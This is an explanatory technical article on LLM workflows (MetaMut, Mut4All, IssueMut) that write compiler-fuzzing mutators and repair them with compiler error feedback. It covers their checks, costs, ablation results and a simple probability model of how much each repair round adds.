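# LLM workflows with separate invention, implementation and repair roles, and the use of compiler errors to correct generated code

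## MetaMut: a three-stage workflow that writes program mutators

Compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run, contain bugs, and one standard way to find them is fuzzing, which means running the compiler on a very large number of test programs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers produce these programs by editing existing ones with mutators, small programs that each make one kind of change, such as duplicating a statement or swapping two expressions. A fuzzer with few mutators can produce only a narrow range of test programs. Writing more mutators by hand is slow because the programmer has to know the compiler's internals and make sure that each edit leaves a legal program. If the compiler rejects a program at a syntax or type check, its deeper parts never run on that program.

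Ou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Mutators Reloaded*, used a large language model (LLM) to write program mutators. Their system, MetaMut, works in three fixed stages. OpenAI's GPT-4 invents a mutator and describes it in words, then writes the code, then repairs the code using error messages until it passes a set of checks or the attempts run out. The paper is a useful first case mostly because the researchers categorized the faults that the repair stage fixed and gave a reason for every mutator they discarded.

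MetaMut uses one model for all three stages and changes only the prompt and its accompanying material from one to the next. The success rates are those of a 2023 model, and anyone who repeats the experiment will probably have to use a newer one. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* (2026) set October 23, 2026 as the day gpt-4-0613 and GPT-4 Turbo would stop accepting requests, and OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included them.

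### Inventing a mutator in words

The invention stage produces a name and a short description, but no code. The prompt by Ou and colleagues describes a mutation operator as one that "performs [Action] on [Program Structure]" and lists options for each slot. The actions, such as Add, Copy, Swap, Inline, Lift and Inverse, come from function names in Clang, an open-source C compiler. The program structures are all the node types in Clang's abstract syntax tree, which the compiler builds when it parses a program. For example, pairing "Modify" with "ArrayDimension" gives a mutator that changes the size of an array.

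The prompt also includes the names and descriptions of the mutators generated so far, with an instruction not to repeat them. The researchers encourage the model to try actions and structures that are not on the lists but are related to the listed ones. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to a fairly high 0.8 so that repeated calls give different ideas.

The encouragement had some effect. Of the 118 mutators that the researchers accepted, they class 33 as not strictly following the frame. One turns a block of code into a function call, and another rewrites a switch statement as a chain of if-else statements. In the researchers' comparison, MetaMut's mutators missed 17 crashes that other fuzzers found. The researchers attribute this partly to the frame, which describes one action on one structure and cannot express what some hand-written mutators do.

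This stage produced the paper's running example, a mutator named ModifyFunctionReturnTypeToVoid. In C, a function declared "void" returns no value. As described, the mutator changes a function's return type to void, deletes its return statements and replaces each use of the function's result with a default value. Neither list included "void" as a return type.

### Filling in a template

A description like that is awkward to implement. The code has to find a function, all its return statements and every call to it, then rewrite them all consistently through Clang's intricate, low-level programming interfaces. Ou and colleagues judged that GPT-4 could not go directly from the description to working code, so they made the task smaller in two ways.

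MetaMut's developers first wrapped Clang's interfaces in a set of simpler functions. One removes a parameter from a function declaration along with the adjacent comma. Another checks whether an operator such as multiplication is legal for two given operands, and a third picks a random element from a list. One researcher wrote this layer in about two days.

They also gave the model a partly written C++ class in place of a blank page. Comments in it lay out the steps:

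1. traverse the syntax tree;
2. collect the places where the mutation could apply;
3. select one of them;
4. check that the edit would be legal there;
5. make the edit;
6. return "true" if anything changed.

The prompt includes one complete mutator, with its name and description, as an example of a filled-in template. GPT-4 then completes the class in a single reply.

Its first attempt at ModifyFunctionReturnTypeToVoid looked right. It chose a function at random, replaced the return type with "void", deleted the return statements and reported success, and Clang compiled it without complaint. The fault lay in the programs it produced. Suppose a test file holds two functions (a made-up file, smaller than those in the paper):

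```c
int foo(void) { return 7; }
int main(void) { int x = foo(); return x; }
```

If the mutator picks `foo`, the printed code would turn the file into this:

```c
void foo(void) { ; }
int main(void) { int x = foo(); ; }
```

The call to `foo` no longer returns a value, so the compiler rejects the assignment to `x`. GPT-4 had declared a list to store the function calls but never used it when editing.

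### Six checks, from simplest to hardest

MetaMut finds faults of this kind by running each new mutator on test programs. GPT-4 also writes these programs, using the mutator's name and description to produce code to which the mutator can apply. MetaMut then runs six checks in a fixed order. The table lists each check, the material sent back to the model after a failure, and the number of faults of that type that the loop fixed during the unattended run of 100 attempts.

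| Check | What the model receives after a failure | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The mutator compiles | The compiler's error message | 55 |
| 2. The mutator finishes and does not hang | The test program and a stack trace (the list of functions active at that moment) | 0 |
| 3. The mutator does not crash | A stack trace | 4 |
| 4. The mutator outputs something | The test program | 11 |
| 5. The output differs from the input | The test program | 1 |
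| 6. The edited program compiles | The test program, the edited program and the compiler's error message | 36 |

After each attempt, the workflow sends GPT-4 only the simplest check that the mutator failed. If the mutator does not compile, checks 2 to 6 cannot run. If it crashes on one test and produces an illegal program on another, the workflow reports the crash first. GPT-4 then returns a corrected version, and the checks start again from the first. The loop ends when all six pass or after 27 repair attempts. If the mutator still fails at that limit, a person can step in, though nobody did in the unattended run.

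The first version of ModifyFunctionReturnTypeToVoid passed checks 1 to 5 and failed check 6. Two rounds of feedback led to a version that keeps, for every function, a record of its own return statements and its own calls, and that replaces each call to the chosen function with a constant: 0.0 if the function used to return a floating-point number, and 0 otherwise. On the small file above it would produce:

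```c
void foo(void) { ; }
int main(void) { int x = 0; return x; }
```

The repair changed more than the reported error required. The first version deleted the return statements of every function in the file, including `main`, while the corrected version deletes only those in the chosen function. A C compiler ordinarily gives a warning, not an error, for a missing return statement, so check 6 alone would not have forced this additional change. The corrected code is still imperfect as printed, because it replaces a call with 0, which works for a function that returned an integer or a pointer but not for one that returned a structure.

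The compiler checks two different programs in this loop. In check 1 it compiles the mutator, a C++ program that GPT-4 wrote, and any error message points to a line of that program. In check 6 it compiles the C program that the mutator has edited, which tests the mutator's behaviour. An error message then concerns a file GPT-4 did not write, and the model has to work out which part of the mutator caused the error. The two kinds of compiler message account for 91 of the 107 faults fixed (85 percent). But 52 of the 107 were in mutators that had already compiled, so a workflow that stopped once the code compiled would have missed them.

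### The unattended run

Ou and colleagues produced their mutators in two passes. In the first, one of them spent about two weeks working with GPT-4, rewriting prompts, adjusting the helper functions and correcting mutators that the model could not fix. This produced 68 "supervised" mutators, all valid because a person had made sure of it. The team then froze the prompts and started the workflow 100 times without intervening, so only this second pass is evidence of how well the workflow performs automatically.

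Service errors such as rate limits and timeouts ended 24 of the 100 attempts. Of the other 76, 50 (66 percent) produced a mutator that the researchers accepted as valid, meaning it behaved as described on every test program, including tests the researchers added. Two researchers judged each mutator independently and discussed any disagreements.

Of the 50 valid mutators, 23 needed no repair, and the loop fixed 107 faults in the other 27. The paper reports an average of 3.96 fixes per valid mutator, but that figure covers only the 27 that needed repair. The average across all 50 is 2.14.

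These counts cover only faults that the loop fixed. Some mutators did hang, even though the count for check 2 is zero. The researchers saw hangs among the mutators they rejected, and they name hangs as an example of a complex fault that GPT-4 failed to correct. Compile errors may top the table partly because they are easy to repair when the compiler reports the line.

The published figures allow only a range for the recovery rate, the share of initially failing mutators that passed the automatic checks after repair. Six mutators never passed, and 27 accepted mutators passed after repair. Another 20 passed the checks but failed human review, and the paper does not report how many of those had been repaired first. If none had, repair recovered 27 of 33 failing mutators (82 percent). If all 20 had, it recovered 47 of 53 (89 percent), but the researchers accepted only 27 of those 53, about half.

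### Passing every check and still being wrong

Of the 26 rejected mutators, six never got through the loop. Ten passed it but produced programs that did not compile when the researchers ran more demanding tests. Seven did not match their descriptions. Three duplicated earlier mutators, even though the prompt listed the earlier names.

People rejected 20 (29 percent) of the 70 mutators that passed every automatic check. Three of the 20 were duplicates, and the other 17 (24 percent of the 70) had faults that the checks missed.

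One of the seven mismatches shows how a fault can pass all six checks. A mutator named InverseUnaryOperator was supposed to apply an operator twice, turning `-a` into `-(-a)`, but GPT-4's code produced `-(--a)`. In C, `--a` subtracts one from `a`, so the mutated program is legal but has a different meaning. The fault passes because the program compiles and differs from the input, nothing hangs or crashes, and no check compares the edit with the mutator's description. Ou and colleagues correctly call their checks necessary but not sufficient.

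The ten mutators that failed harder tests point to another weakness. GPT-4 wrote both the mutator and its test programs from the same one-sentence description, so it could easily overlook the same case in both.

Even the accepted mutators often break the programs they edit. In 24-hour runs on programs from the test suites of Clang and GCC, another open-source C compiler, 72 percent of the programs edited by the unsupervised set compiled, compared with 74 percent for the supervised set. GrayC, a fuzzer with a handful of hand-written mutators, reached 99 percent. A fuzzer can tolerate losing a quarter of its output because it produces about eleven programs a second and a rejected one wastes almost no compute. Most other software can't tolerate that failure rate, so this acceptance standard would be too loose for, say, a tool that rewrites production code.

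According to the MetaMut project page, the published collection has over 200 mutators, up from 118 in the paper. The setup instructions warn of crashes and "mis-mutation" because most of the mutators were generated without human interaction, so users should expect some of them to be wrong.

Later work on LLM-written mutators still involves people, though not always at the end. Wang, Choi and colleagues (2026) generate mutators for network protocols in *Enhancing Protocol Fuzzing via LLM-Generated Semantic-Aware Mutators*. Two of them check the message templates by hand before the model writes any code from them. Fewer than ten percent of the templates needed a correction, and each correction was a small local edit. Automatic checks cover the later components, and some test more than legality. For example, a generated parser and its counterpart must turn a valid message into fields and back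 into the identical message. The researchers add that such checks cannot guarantee correctness.

### What a mutator cost

MetaMut used an average of about 8,600 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill LLM use) per mutator, which cost roughly 0.50 dollars at GPT-4 prices or 0.17 dollars with GPT-4 Turbo. Invention used about 1,200 tokens, implementation 2,500 and repair 4,900. Repair took an even larger share of the time, averaging 281 of 346 seconds, or 81 percent. For each request, the workflow waited about 43 seconds for the model and spent about 17 seconds compiling, running and collecting errors.

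The median mutator needed two repair exchanges and the mean was four, but the longest recorded repair took 23. Rounds that late usually fix few programs for the resources they use.

The cost of a usable mutator may not be exactly 0.50 dollars. The lowest recorded number of repair exchanges is one, although 23 of the accepted mutators needed no repair, and the mean of 4.0 is close to the 3.96 fixes per repaired mutator. The averages may therefore cover only mutators that went through repair. If so, a mutator that was correct at first would have cost less, using about 3,700 tokens. The highest recorded number is 23 exchanges, below the cap of 27, so the figures also seem to leave out attempts that reached the cap. If the 26 rejected attempts cost as much on average as the accepted ones, the cost per accepted mutator is about 0.76 dollars.

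That is still very little, and it is a one-time expense, because a finished mutator runs without calling a model. Ou and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4 write the test programs directly, on the scale of their fuzzing campaign, would have cost about a million dollars. The 0.50 dollars does not include the larger expense of human labor: two weeks on prompts and corrections, two days on the helper functions, and the time of two people who reviewed every mutator.

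### What the mutators found

Over eight months the researchers ran all 118 mutators against recent versions of GCC and Clang and reported 131 bugs, 81 in Clang and 50 in GCC. Developers reproduced 129 of them and had fixed 35 when the paper appeared. Thirteen duplicated earlier reports. Eighty-three of the bugs were beyond the compiler's front end, which checks syntax and types, so the edited programs were legal enough to reach the deeper stages.

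The mutator ModifyFunctionReturnTypeToVoid exposed one of the compiler bugs. It was applied to a program from GCC's test suite that contains a function with 4,096 jumps followed by two labelled return statements. The mutator made the function void and removed the returns, leaving nothing after the two labels. Clang 17 failed an internal consistency check on the result.

In a separate 24-hour comparison with four earlier fuzzers, the 68 supervised mutators triggered 90 distinct crashes and the 50 unsupervised ones triggered 59. The four earlier fuzzers together found 34. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) later reran both sets five times each on newer compilers, GCC 15 and Clang 20. Both sets still triggered crashes, averaging 37.0 and 24.6. If the higher number belongs to the supervised set, as the order in which the paper names the sets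 suggests, the ratio between the two is about 1.5 to 1, almost the same as in the original experiment. Mutators derived from old bug reports did better, averaging 64.0 crashes, but the study compares finished mutators, not ways of writing them.

The gap between the supervised and unsupervised sets cannot be attributed to human correction alone, because the sets also differ in size (68 against 50 mutators) and the prompts were still changing while the supervised set was being developed.

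The bug count is good evidence that the mutators are useful, but weaker evidence that the workflow is reliable. People helped with more than half of the 118 mutators, and odd programs are useful for fuzzing however they are produced. Ou and colleagues remark that even the faulty InverseUnaryOperator might have been worth keeping for fuzzing.

### No second workflow to compare with

MetaMut has several parts that could each explain its results: the sentence frame, the simplified interfaces, the template, the worked example, the error messages, the order of the checks, and the split between inventing and implementing. The researchers ran only the complete system, so the paper doesn't show how much each part contributed. They state that writing a mutator end to end was beyond the models of the time, but they report no figures for an attempt, so it is unclear how well a single long prompt would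 have worked with the same helper functions. The effect of the invention stage is also unknown, because they didn't compare it with descriptions written by a person, who could have produced 100 in an afternoon.

An alternative to MetaMut's repair loop is to discard a failed mutator and generate a new one from the same description. Of the 76 completed attempts, 23 (30 percent) produced an accepted mutator without repair. If each new attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed in 66 percent of cases, the same share that MetaMut reached with repair. Token use would also have been similar, since an implementation attempt used about 2,500 tokens and an average repair about 4,900. This rough estimate favors regeneration, because the model will probably fail again on a description it has already failed to implement, so repair may well have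 been the better choice. The paper does not include an experiment comparing the two.

Such experiments need a second version of the system that lacks only one part. *Mut4All* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to MetaMut that divides inventing, implementing and repairing among three agents. An agent is an LLM inside a program that gives it a task, passes it information and acts on its output. Because the agents are separate, researchers can remove one and count the valid mutators the system still produces.

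## Mut4All: three specialised agents and the effect of removing two of them

Mut4All follows MetaMut's order of work but gives each job to a separate agent with its own prompt, inputs and settings. MetaMut's model got its ideas by combining actions and program structures from two lists. Wang and colleagues instead start every mutator from a real compiler bug report, on the theory that language features that broke a compiler once will probably break one again. Mut4All writes mutators for C++ and for Rust, a systems language with a strict compiler, without human correction. It uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

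### One bug report, one mutator

| Agent | Receives | Returns | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | The title of a bug report, the program that triggered the bug, the compiler's output | One specification in words, with a before-and-after example | 0.8 |
| Implementation | The specification, a code template, some hand-written mutators | Code only | 0.4 |
| Refinement | The failing code and the compiler error messages | Corrected code only | 0.2 |

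Wang and colleagues collected fixed or resolved bug reports from the public repositories of Clang and of rustc, the main Rust compiler, and picked 500 at random for each language. In the invention prompt, they instruct the model to act as a compiler expert, identify the language feature behind the failure, and design exactly one mutator around it. They prohibit superficial edits and discourage invented variable names, so that the mutator will apply to programs other than the one in the report.

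The implementation agent fills in a template, as GPT-4 did in MetaMut. The C++ template contains the code for walking through Clang's syntax tree and has blanks for the kind of node to match and the edit to make. Rust mutators use a library called syn, which parses source code into a similar tree. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on 20 hand-written mutators, ten per language, to teach it the current versions of the programming interfaces. The training cost $8.62.

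The refinement agent repairs the mutator. It has up to ten rounds, and the workflow discards a mutator that still has errors after that. The published prompt instructs the model to fix the errors without changing the mutation logic, but it does not include the specification. The agent can therefore preserve the first draft's logic without being able to check whether it does what the specification requires.

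Wang and colleagues chose the falling temperatures to get varied ideas and stable code. They tested this choice on 50 reports per language, changing one agent's temperature at a time. The default settings produced the most valid mutators, but with so few reports, small differences between settings could be due to chance.

### Repairing a call to a deprecated interface

One of the C++ mutators came from a report that Clang crashed on a class containing a member of its own type. C++ forbids such a class because each object would have to contain another, without end. Clang should have printed an error, but it went into infinite recursion. The invention agent turned the report into a mutator that gives any class a member of its own type.

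The implementation agent's first draft used a deprecated part of Clang's programming interface, and the compiler rejected it. The refinement agent received the error message and returned a version that compiled. Applied to a small test program, the finished mutator produced this:

```cpp
struct S {
  int s;
  S t;   // the mutator added this line
};
auto t = __builtin_bit_cast(S, (0));
```

GCC crashed on it, and GCC's maintainers confirmed a new bug. Conditions were good for compiler feedback here, because the compiler error concerned the mutator's own code and a local fix left the idea behind the mutator intact.

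The example also makes it unclear how Mut4All validates its mutators. Wang and colleagues write that the refinement loop runs each mutator on the bug-triggering programs from the reports and sends back errors if the mutator, or a program it has edited, fails to compile. This mutator could hardly have passed that check, since the line it adds is always illegal. The example fits better with their later, looser definition of a valid mutator as one that compiles, runs on the test programs without errors, and changes at least one of them.

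He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several compiler fuzzers in *FeatureFuzz* and found that 48 percent of Mut4All's programs were valid, against 85 percent of MetaMut's. Mut4All probably lacks an effective version of MetaMut's sixth check, which required the edited program to compile.

### What 500 bug reports yield

| Outcome | Rust | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Needed no repair | 103 | 236 |
| Failed at first, compiled after repair | 326 | 176 |
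| Still failing after ten rounds | 71 | 88 |
| Compiled, but changed no test program | 110 | 9 |
| Valid | 319 (64%) | 403 (81%) |

The first two rows are calculated from the published counts. Of the 500 Rust mutators, 397 needed at least one repair round. Repair made 326 of these compile, a recovery rate of 82 percent, and the other 71 never compiled. For C++, 264 mutators needed at least one round. Repair made 176 of these compile, a recovery rate of 67 percent, and the other 88 never compiled.

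After repair, the two languages have almost the same compile rate, 86 percent for Rust and 82 percent for C++. The valid shares are much further apart because 110 of the compiled Rust mutators did nothing. Typically the code searched for a pattern so specific that no test program contained it. Such a mutator is legal code, so the compiler reports no error. Mut4All discards these mutators, 22 percent of its Rust attempts, without a further repair round, whereas MetaMut told the model when a mutator's output matched its input.

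The Rust recovery rate therefore overstates how often repair produced a usable mutator. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 110 idle mutators had gone through repair. Depending on that number, between 54 and 80 percent of the initially failing Rust mutators became valid, compared with 63 to 67 percent for C++.

Two of the researchers compared a sample of 175 valid Rust mutators and 197 valid C++ mutators with their specifications. Only 44 percent of the Rust sample and 37 percent of the C++ sample did what the specification described. Extrapolated to all 500 reports, this means about 28 percent for Rust and 30 percent for C++ led to a valid mutator that matched its specification, so C++ has a much smaller lead than it does when all valid mutators are counted.

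The most common fault was a wrong edit, which affected 31 percent of the valid mutators in both Rust and C++. In one case, the specification was to delete the right-hand side of an assignment, but the code also deleted the semicolon. Another 11 percent in Rust and 22 percent in C++ searched for the wrong part of the program, often because the model had copied a variable name from the specification's example and searched for that name. The remaining faulty mutators, 14 percent in Rust and 10 percent in C++, skipped a step, for example by removing a parameter from a function's signature without removing its uses in the body.

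MetaMut did better by a similar standard, with reviewers accepting 50 of 76 completed attempts. The comparison is loose because MetaMut's specifications came from a simple frame and covered only C, while Mut4All's often involve templates and generic types, which are harder to edit correctly. The refinement agent's inputs probably also contribute to the gap, since it receives compiler errors but no specification, and code with any of the three faults can still compile.

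A mutator that does not match its specification can still be useful for fuzzing. About 65 percent of the mutators that exposed confirmed bugs matched their specifications, compared with roughly 40 percent of all valid mutators. By these figures, a mutator that matched its specification was nearly three times as likely to expose a confirmed bug as one that did not.

### Fine-tuning and the choice of model

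Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced 698 valid mutators from the same 1,000 reports. The default version, fine-tuned on 20 examples, produced 722, and a version fine-tuned on 40 produced 626. The gain of 24 is small enough to be chance, particularly as the paper gives only one total per setting. The loss of 96 between 20 and 40 examples is too large to be chance, and three quarters of it was in Rust. Wang and colleagues suggest that the quality of the examples matters more than the number.

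Wang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with three open-weight models. Qwen3 32B produced 558 valid mutators, DeepSeek-V3.2 532 and Llama 3.3 70B 450. GPT-4o was ahead of all three even without fine-tuning. All four models are behind the leading models of late 2026, so a rerun today would probably produce more valid mutators, but it's unclear whether better models would also close the gap between valid and faithful mutators.

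### Bugs found, and a conflicting test

For the main bug hunt, Wang and colleagues processed 200 more reports per language, which brought the collection to 444 Rust and 561 C++ mutators. They ran these on GCC, Clang, rustc and gccrs, a Rust front end for GCC, and reported 100 bugs. Developers confirmed 61 as new and fixed 35 of those. They declined to fix 2 that involved internal compiler features. Another 18 were duplicates, and 19 were still unconfirmed. One mutator replaced a small integer with 1024 in a built-in size check, which exposed a Clang crash that had gone unnoticed for nearly six years.

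The number of confirmed bugs reached 44 for Rust after 500 reports and 17 for C++ after 400. Neither number rose between then and 700 reports, although the mutators kept reaching new lines of compiler code.

In the researchers' own comparison, Mut4All reached more lines of GCC and Clang than MetaMut and five other C++ fuzzers, and found 13 C++ crashes that none of the others found. He et al. got the opposite result when they ran each fuzzer five times for 24 hours on GCC 13 and LLVM 18, which includes Clang 18. MetaMut found 60 distinct crashes and Mut4All found 11, five of which no other fuzzer found. MetaMut also reached more code in both compilers.

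He and colleagues added MetaMut's coverage feedback to Mut4All, so that edited programs reaching new compiler code were kept for further editing. The setup was therefore not obviously unfair to Mut4All. Their interest in their own competing tool, which found 167 crashes, would not by itself explain a gap between two of its rivals. The starting programs may explain more of the gap. He and colleagues used GCC's test suite for both systems, while Wang and colleagues used a larger collection, which they had expanded by swapping syntax subtrees between programs. The conflict remains unresolved, so Mut4All's superiority to MetaMut on C++ is not established.

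### Removing one agent at a time

Wang and colleagues built two reduced versions of Mut4All, one without the invention agent and one without the refinement agent. They kept the implementation agent in both because it writes the code. They also built a third version that kept all the agents but skipped the expansion of the starting programs. They then counted how many of the full system's confirmed crashes each version could reproduce.

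| Version | rustc | gccrs | GCC | Clang | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 26 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 57 |
| Without invention | 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Without refinement | 14 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 33 |
| Without expanded starting programs | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 42 |

Removing the invention agent reduced the number of crashes found by 68 percent, and removing the refinement agent reduced it by 42 percent. The data contain two small inconsistencies that do not affect the overall pattern. The bug-status table lists 7 confirmed bugs for GCC and 10 for Clang, the reverse of the numbers here, and the text attributes three of the C++ bugs to disagreements between compilers, not crashes.

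A bigger problem is that the comparison counts only the 57 crashes that the full system found. The full system therefore scores 57 by construction, and a reduced version gets no credit for a crash that the full system missed. The model and the fuzzer both make random choices, so a second run of the full system, with newly generated mutators, would also miss some of the 57. Wang and colleagues did not report such a run, so nobody knows whether it would have missed a few of them or many.

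Other results suggest that the second run might miss quite a few crashes. Skipping the expansion of the starting programs, which involves no LLM, reduced the number of crashes found by 15. With Qwen3 in place of GPT-4o, Mut4All produced 77 percent as many valid mutators but found only 24 of the 57 crashes. Some of that loss must come from weaker mutators, though some may come from the mutators being different.

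The coverage measurements avoid this bias because they count all the compiler code that each version reached. Both reduced versions reached less code than the full system on all four compilers, with a clear gap on GCC and Clang and a smaller one on the Rust compilers. Both agents therefore probably help, but 68 and 42 percent are poor estimates of how much.

The result of removing the invention agent is harder to interpret because only that agent reads the bug reports. Removing it took away both a planning stage and the knowledge of which language features had crashed a compiler before. Wang and colleagues do not describe what the implementation agent received in place of a specification. A cleaner experiment would give the implementation agent the bug report directly and ask for the code in one step, so that only the separate role is removed.

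The loss was also uneven across compilers. Without the invention agent, the system still reproduced 10 of the 14 gccrs crashes, but only 8 of the 43 in the other three compilers. Less targeted edits may be enough to crash gccrs, while crashing the more mature compilers seems to require the knowledge in the reports.

The refinement result is mainly evidence that compiler feedback helps. Without the refinement agent, a mutator that failed to compile stayed broken. By the counts above, at most 339 of the 1,000 candidates passed without repair, fewer than half of the 722 that the full system made usable. The 42 percent drop in crashes is about what one would expect from losing that many mutators. The result does not show that a specialised refinement agent is needed, because the agent that wrote the code could have received the same error messages. Wang and colleagues did not test a version in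 which one agent did all three jobs, and they did not give the versions equal token budgets. Other studies have compared teams with single agents on matched budgets, but for different tasks.

### What the bug reports contribute

IssueMut offers separate evidence on the value of bug reports. Liu and Legunsen used it to derive 587 mutators for C from 1,760 fixed reports about GCC and Clang. They ran these mutators in MetaMut's fuzzing program, so only the mutators differ in the comparison.

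Each mutator comes from a pair of programs. GPT-4o mini receives a bug report with the program that triggered the bug, and writes a nearly identical program that does not trigger it. A researcher checks the pair by hand. The mutator is the edit that turns the second program back into the first. For example, GCC 13 crashed on a function declared "static" but never defined, and the second program declared it "extern" instead. The mutator therefore replaces "extern" with "static". Applied to other programs, it exposed a new bug in Clang, which developers then fixed.

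Invention and implementation are less separate here than in Mut4All. One agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, generalizes the description of the edit, writes three more test pairs and then writes the mutator, usually as a one-line text replacement. A validator runs the mutator on all four pairs, compares the results with the expected programs and accepts the mutator if at least three match. Otherwise, a refiner receives the error messages and the differences between the expected and actual output, for up to five rounds.

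That feedback covers faults that a compiler cannot detect. If a Mut4All mutator deletes one semicolon too many or matches nothing, the refinement agent may never be told, while an expected output would reveal either fault. The IssueMut checks depend on the quality of the test pairs, three of which the model writes itself. The checks are also easier to apply to a text replacement than to a program that rewrites a syntax tree in several places.

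In the 24-hour runs, the bug-history mutators averaged more crashes than either of MetaMut's two sets. Across all the runs, they triggered 64 crashes that neither MetaMut set found. Liu and Legunsen reported 65 bugs, and developers acknowledged 60, nine of them as duplicates. The preprint's abstract implied that MetaMut had missed all 65, but the conference version, *Learning Compiler Fuzzing Mutators from Historical Bugs* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), put the number it missed at 52.

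The result supports the idea that old bug reports are a good source of mutators, but the difference in set size makes it harder to interpret. IssueMut had 587 mutators and MetaMut had 118. Only 60 of IssueMut's (10 percent) contributed to a crash, compared with 44 of MetaMut's (37 percent). A larger set isn't automatically an advantage in a fixed 24 hours, because each mutator gets fewer tries. When the researchers ran only the 104 successful mutators from both systems, they found 20 crashes that none of the larger sets had produced.

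Kitten, a fuzzer that recombines pieces of existing programs without an LLM, found more distinct crashes than IssueMut. It generated 22.1 million programs in the time IssueMut took to generate 6.7 million. Crash counts therefore depend partly on the fuzzer's speed, which is another reason not to use them to judge the agents that wrote the mutators. Liu and Legunsen did not test Mut4All, so there is no direct comparison between it and IssueMut, the other system that learns from bug reports.

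### Where the repair rounds went

Refinement used 47 percent of Mut4All's tokens for Rust and 57 percent for C++. Invention used 36 percent for Rust and 14 percent for C++, and implementation used 17 and 29 percent. Including failed attempts, each valid mutator took about 19,000 tokens in Rust and 25,000 in C++, which cost 0.074 and 0.080 dollars. MetaMut used far fewer tokens per mutator but cost about 0.50 dollars for each, so Mut4All's saving comes from GPT-4o's lower prices. Counting only faithful mutators raises Mut4All's cost to a still low 0.17 dollars or so for Rust and 0.22 for C++.

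Wang and colleagues chose the limit of ten rounds by varying it from 0 to 20 and counting valid mutators. Most of the gain came in the early rounds, with little improvement beyond 10 to 15.

Wang and colleagues report an average of 3.51 refinement rounds per Rust mutator and 2.48 per C++ mutator. These averages appear to cover all 500 candidates in each language, since the 88 C++ failures alone would account for 880 rounds, more than the total for the 264 mutators that needed repair if they had averaged 2.48 rounds each. If so, 71 percent of the C++ rounds and 40 percent of the Rust rounds went to mutators that still failed, and successfully repaired mutators needed an average of about two rounds in C++ and three in Rust.

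Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 72 C++ mutators that remained invalid and found that 67 percent used deprecated interfaces, the same kind of error that the refinement agent fixed in the self-referencing class example. In a sample of 61 invalid Rust mutators, the main cause was calling a function with the wrong arguments, which accounted for 51 percent. The researchers attribute the deprecated calls to old code in the model's training data. An error message can show that a call is invalid without naming its replacement, and then another repair round gives the model little new information. Including current documentation in the prompt might have helped. Wang and colleagues decided against a fixed list of permitted functions because it would have tied the system to particular compiler versions.

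The ablation, the experiment that removed one agent at a time, did not compare the systems at equal token budgets, but the token counts allow a rough estimate. If Mut4All had dropped refinement and spent the same tokens on new bug reports, it could have processed about 1,150 C++ reports instead of 500. At the observed first-pass rate (the share that needed no repair) of 47 percent, those would yield more than 500 valid mutators, compared with 403 from the full system. For Rust, where the first-pass rate was only 21 percent, the same change would yield at most about 195, compared with 319.

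So repair was clearly worthwhile in Rust, while in C++ fresh attempts might have done better. This estimate assumes that new reports are as easy as the original 500, which seems reasonable because the 200 extra reports per language gave almost the same yields. It also ignores quality, and mutators that compile at the first attempt may be simpler and find fewer bugs. In C++, a limit of two or three repair rounds might have worked better than either alternative, because the successful repairs came quickly.

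## How much each further repair round adds: a probability model and its tests

Most of Mut4All's gain from repair came in the early rounds. Repair loops built on other LLMs show the same pattern, and a fairly simple probability model explains much of it. The model also gives a rule for when to drop a failed program and generate a new one.

Most of the experiments below use short Python problems with unit tests. The LLM usually gets back a runtime error or a wrong output, and only sometimes a syntax error of the kind a compiler reports. The arithmetic is the same for any automatic check.

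### The success rate after k rounds

Let p be the first-pass rate. Let r₁ be the share of the failures that round 1 fixes, r₂ the share of the remaining failures that round 2 fixes, and so on. A task stays unsolved only if the first draft fails and every repair round fails too, so:

```
success after k rounds = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) ... (1 − rₖ)
```

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports the counts needed to fill in the probability model. Arimbur ran seven language models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, with up to four repair rounds. In each round, the language model received the problem, its latest program and the error message. The percentages below are calculated from his counts.

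| Model | First pass | Round 1 fixed | Round 2 fixed | Round 3 fixed | Round 4 fixed | Solved in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 10 of 54 (19%) | 4 of 44 (9%) | 1 of 40 (3%) | 1 of 39 (3%) | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 11 of 28 (39%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 1 of 12 (8%) | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 15 of 22 (68%) | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 (14%) | 0 of 6 | 96% |
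| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 16 of 44 (36%) | 6 of 28 (21%) | 5 of 22 (23%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 90% |
| All seven models | 80% | 78 of 229 (34%) | 21 of 151 (14%) | 16 of 130 (12%) | 4 of 114 (4%) | 90% |

With observed repair rates, the formula always matches the results because it only restates them. It becomes a prediction when someone assumes the rates in advance. The simplest assumption is a constant rate. At 34 percent per round, the seven models together would have fixed 78, 51, 34 and 22 tasks in successive rounds, with the number falling because fewer failures remain each time. They actually fixed 78, 21, 16 and 4, so the repair rate itself fell.

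### Why the repair rate falls when no fault gets harder

Suppose 100 programs fail. In every repair round, the model has the same 0.7 chance of fixing the fault in each of 60 programs, and the same 0.1 chance for each of the other 40.

| Round | Easy faults left | Hard faults left | Expected fixes | Share of failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 46 | 46% |
| 2 | 18 | 36 | 16.2 | 30% |
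| 3 | 5.4 | 32.4 | 7.0 | 19% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 13% |

Round 1 fixes most of the easy faults, so round 2 starts with a harder mix. The repair rate keeps falling towards 10 percent, the chance of fixing a hard fault in any one round. More generally, if each fault has its own constant chance of repair, the share fixed in a round is the average chance among the remaining faults. This average falls each round as the easier faults are fixed, unless all the faults are equally hard.

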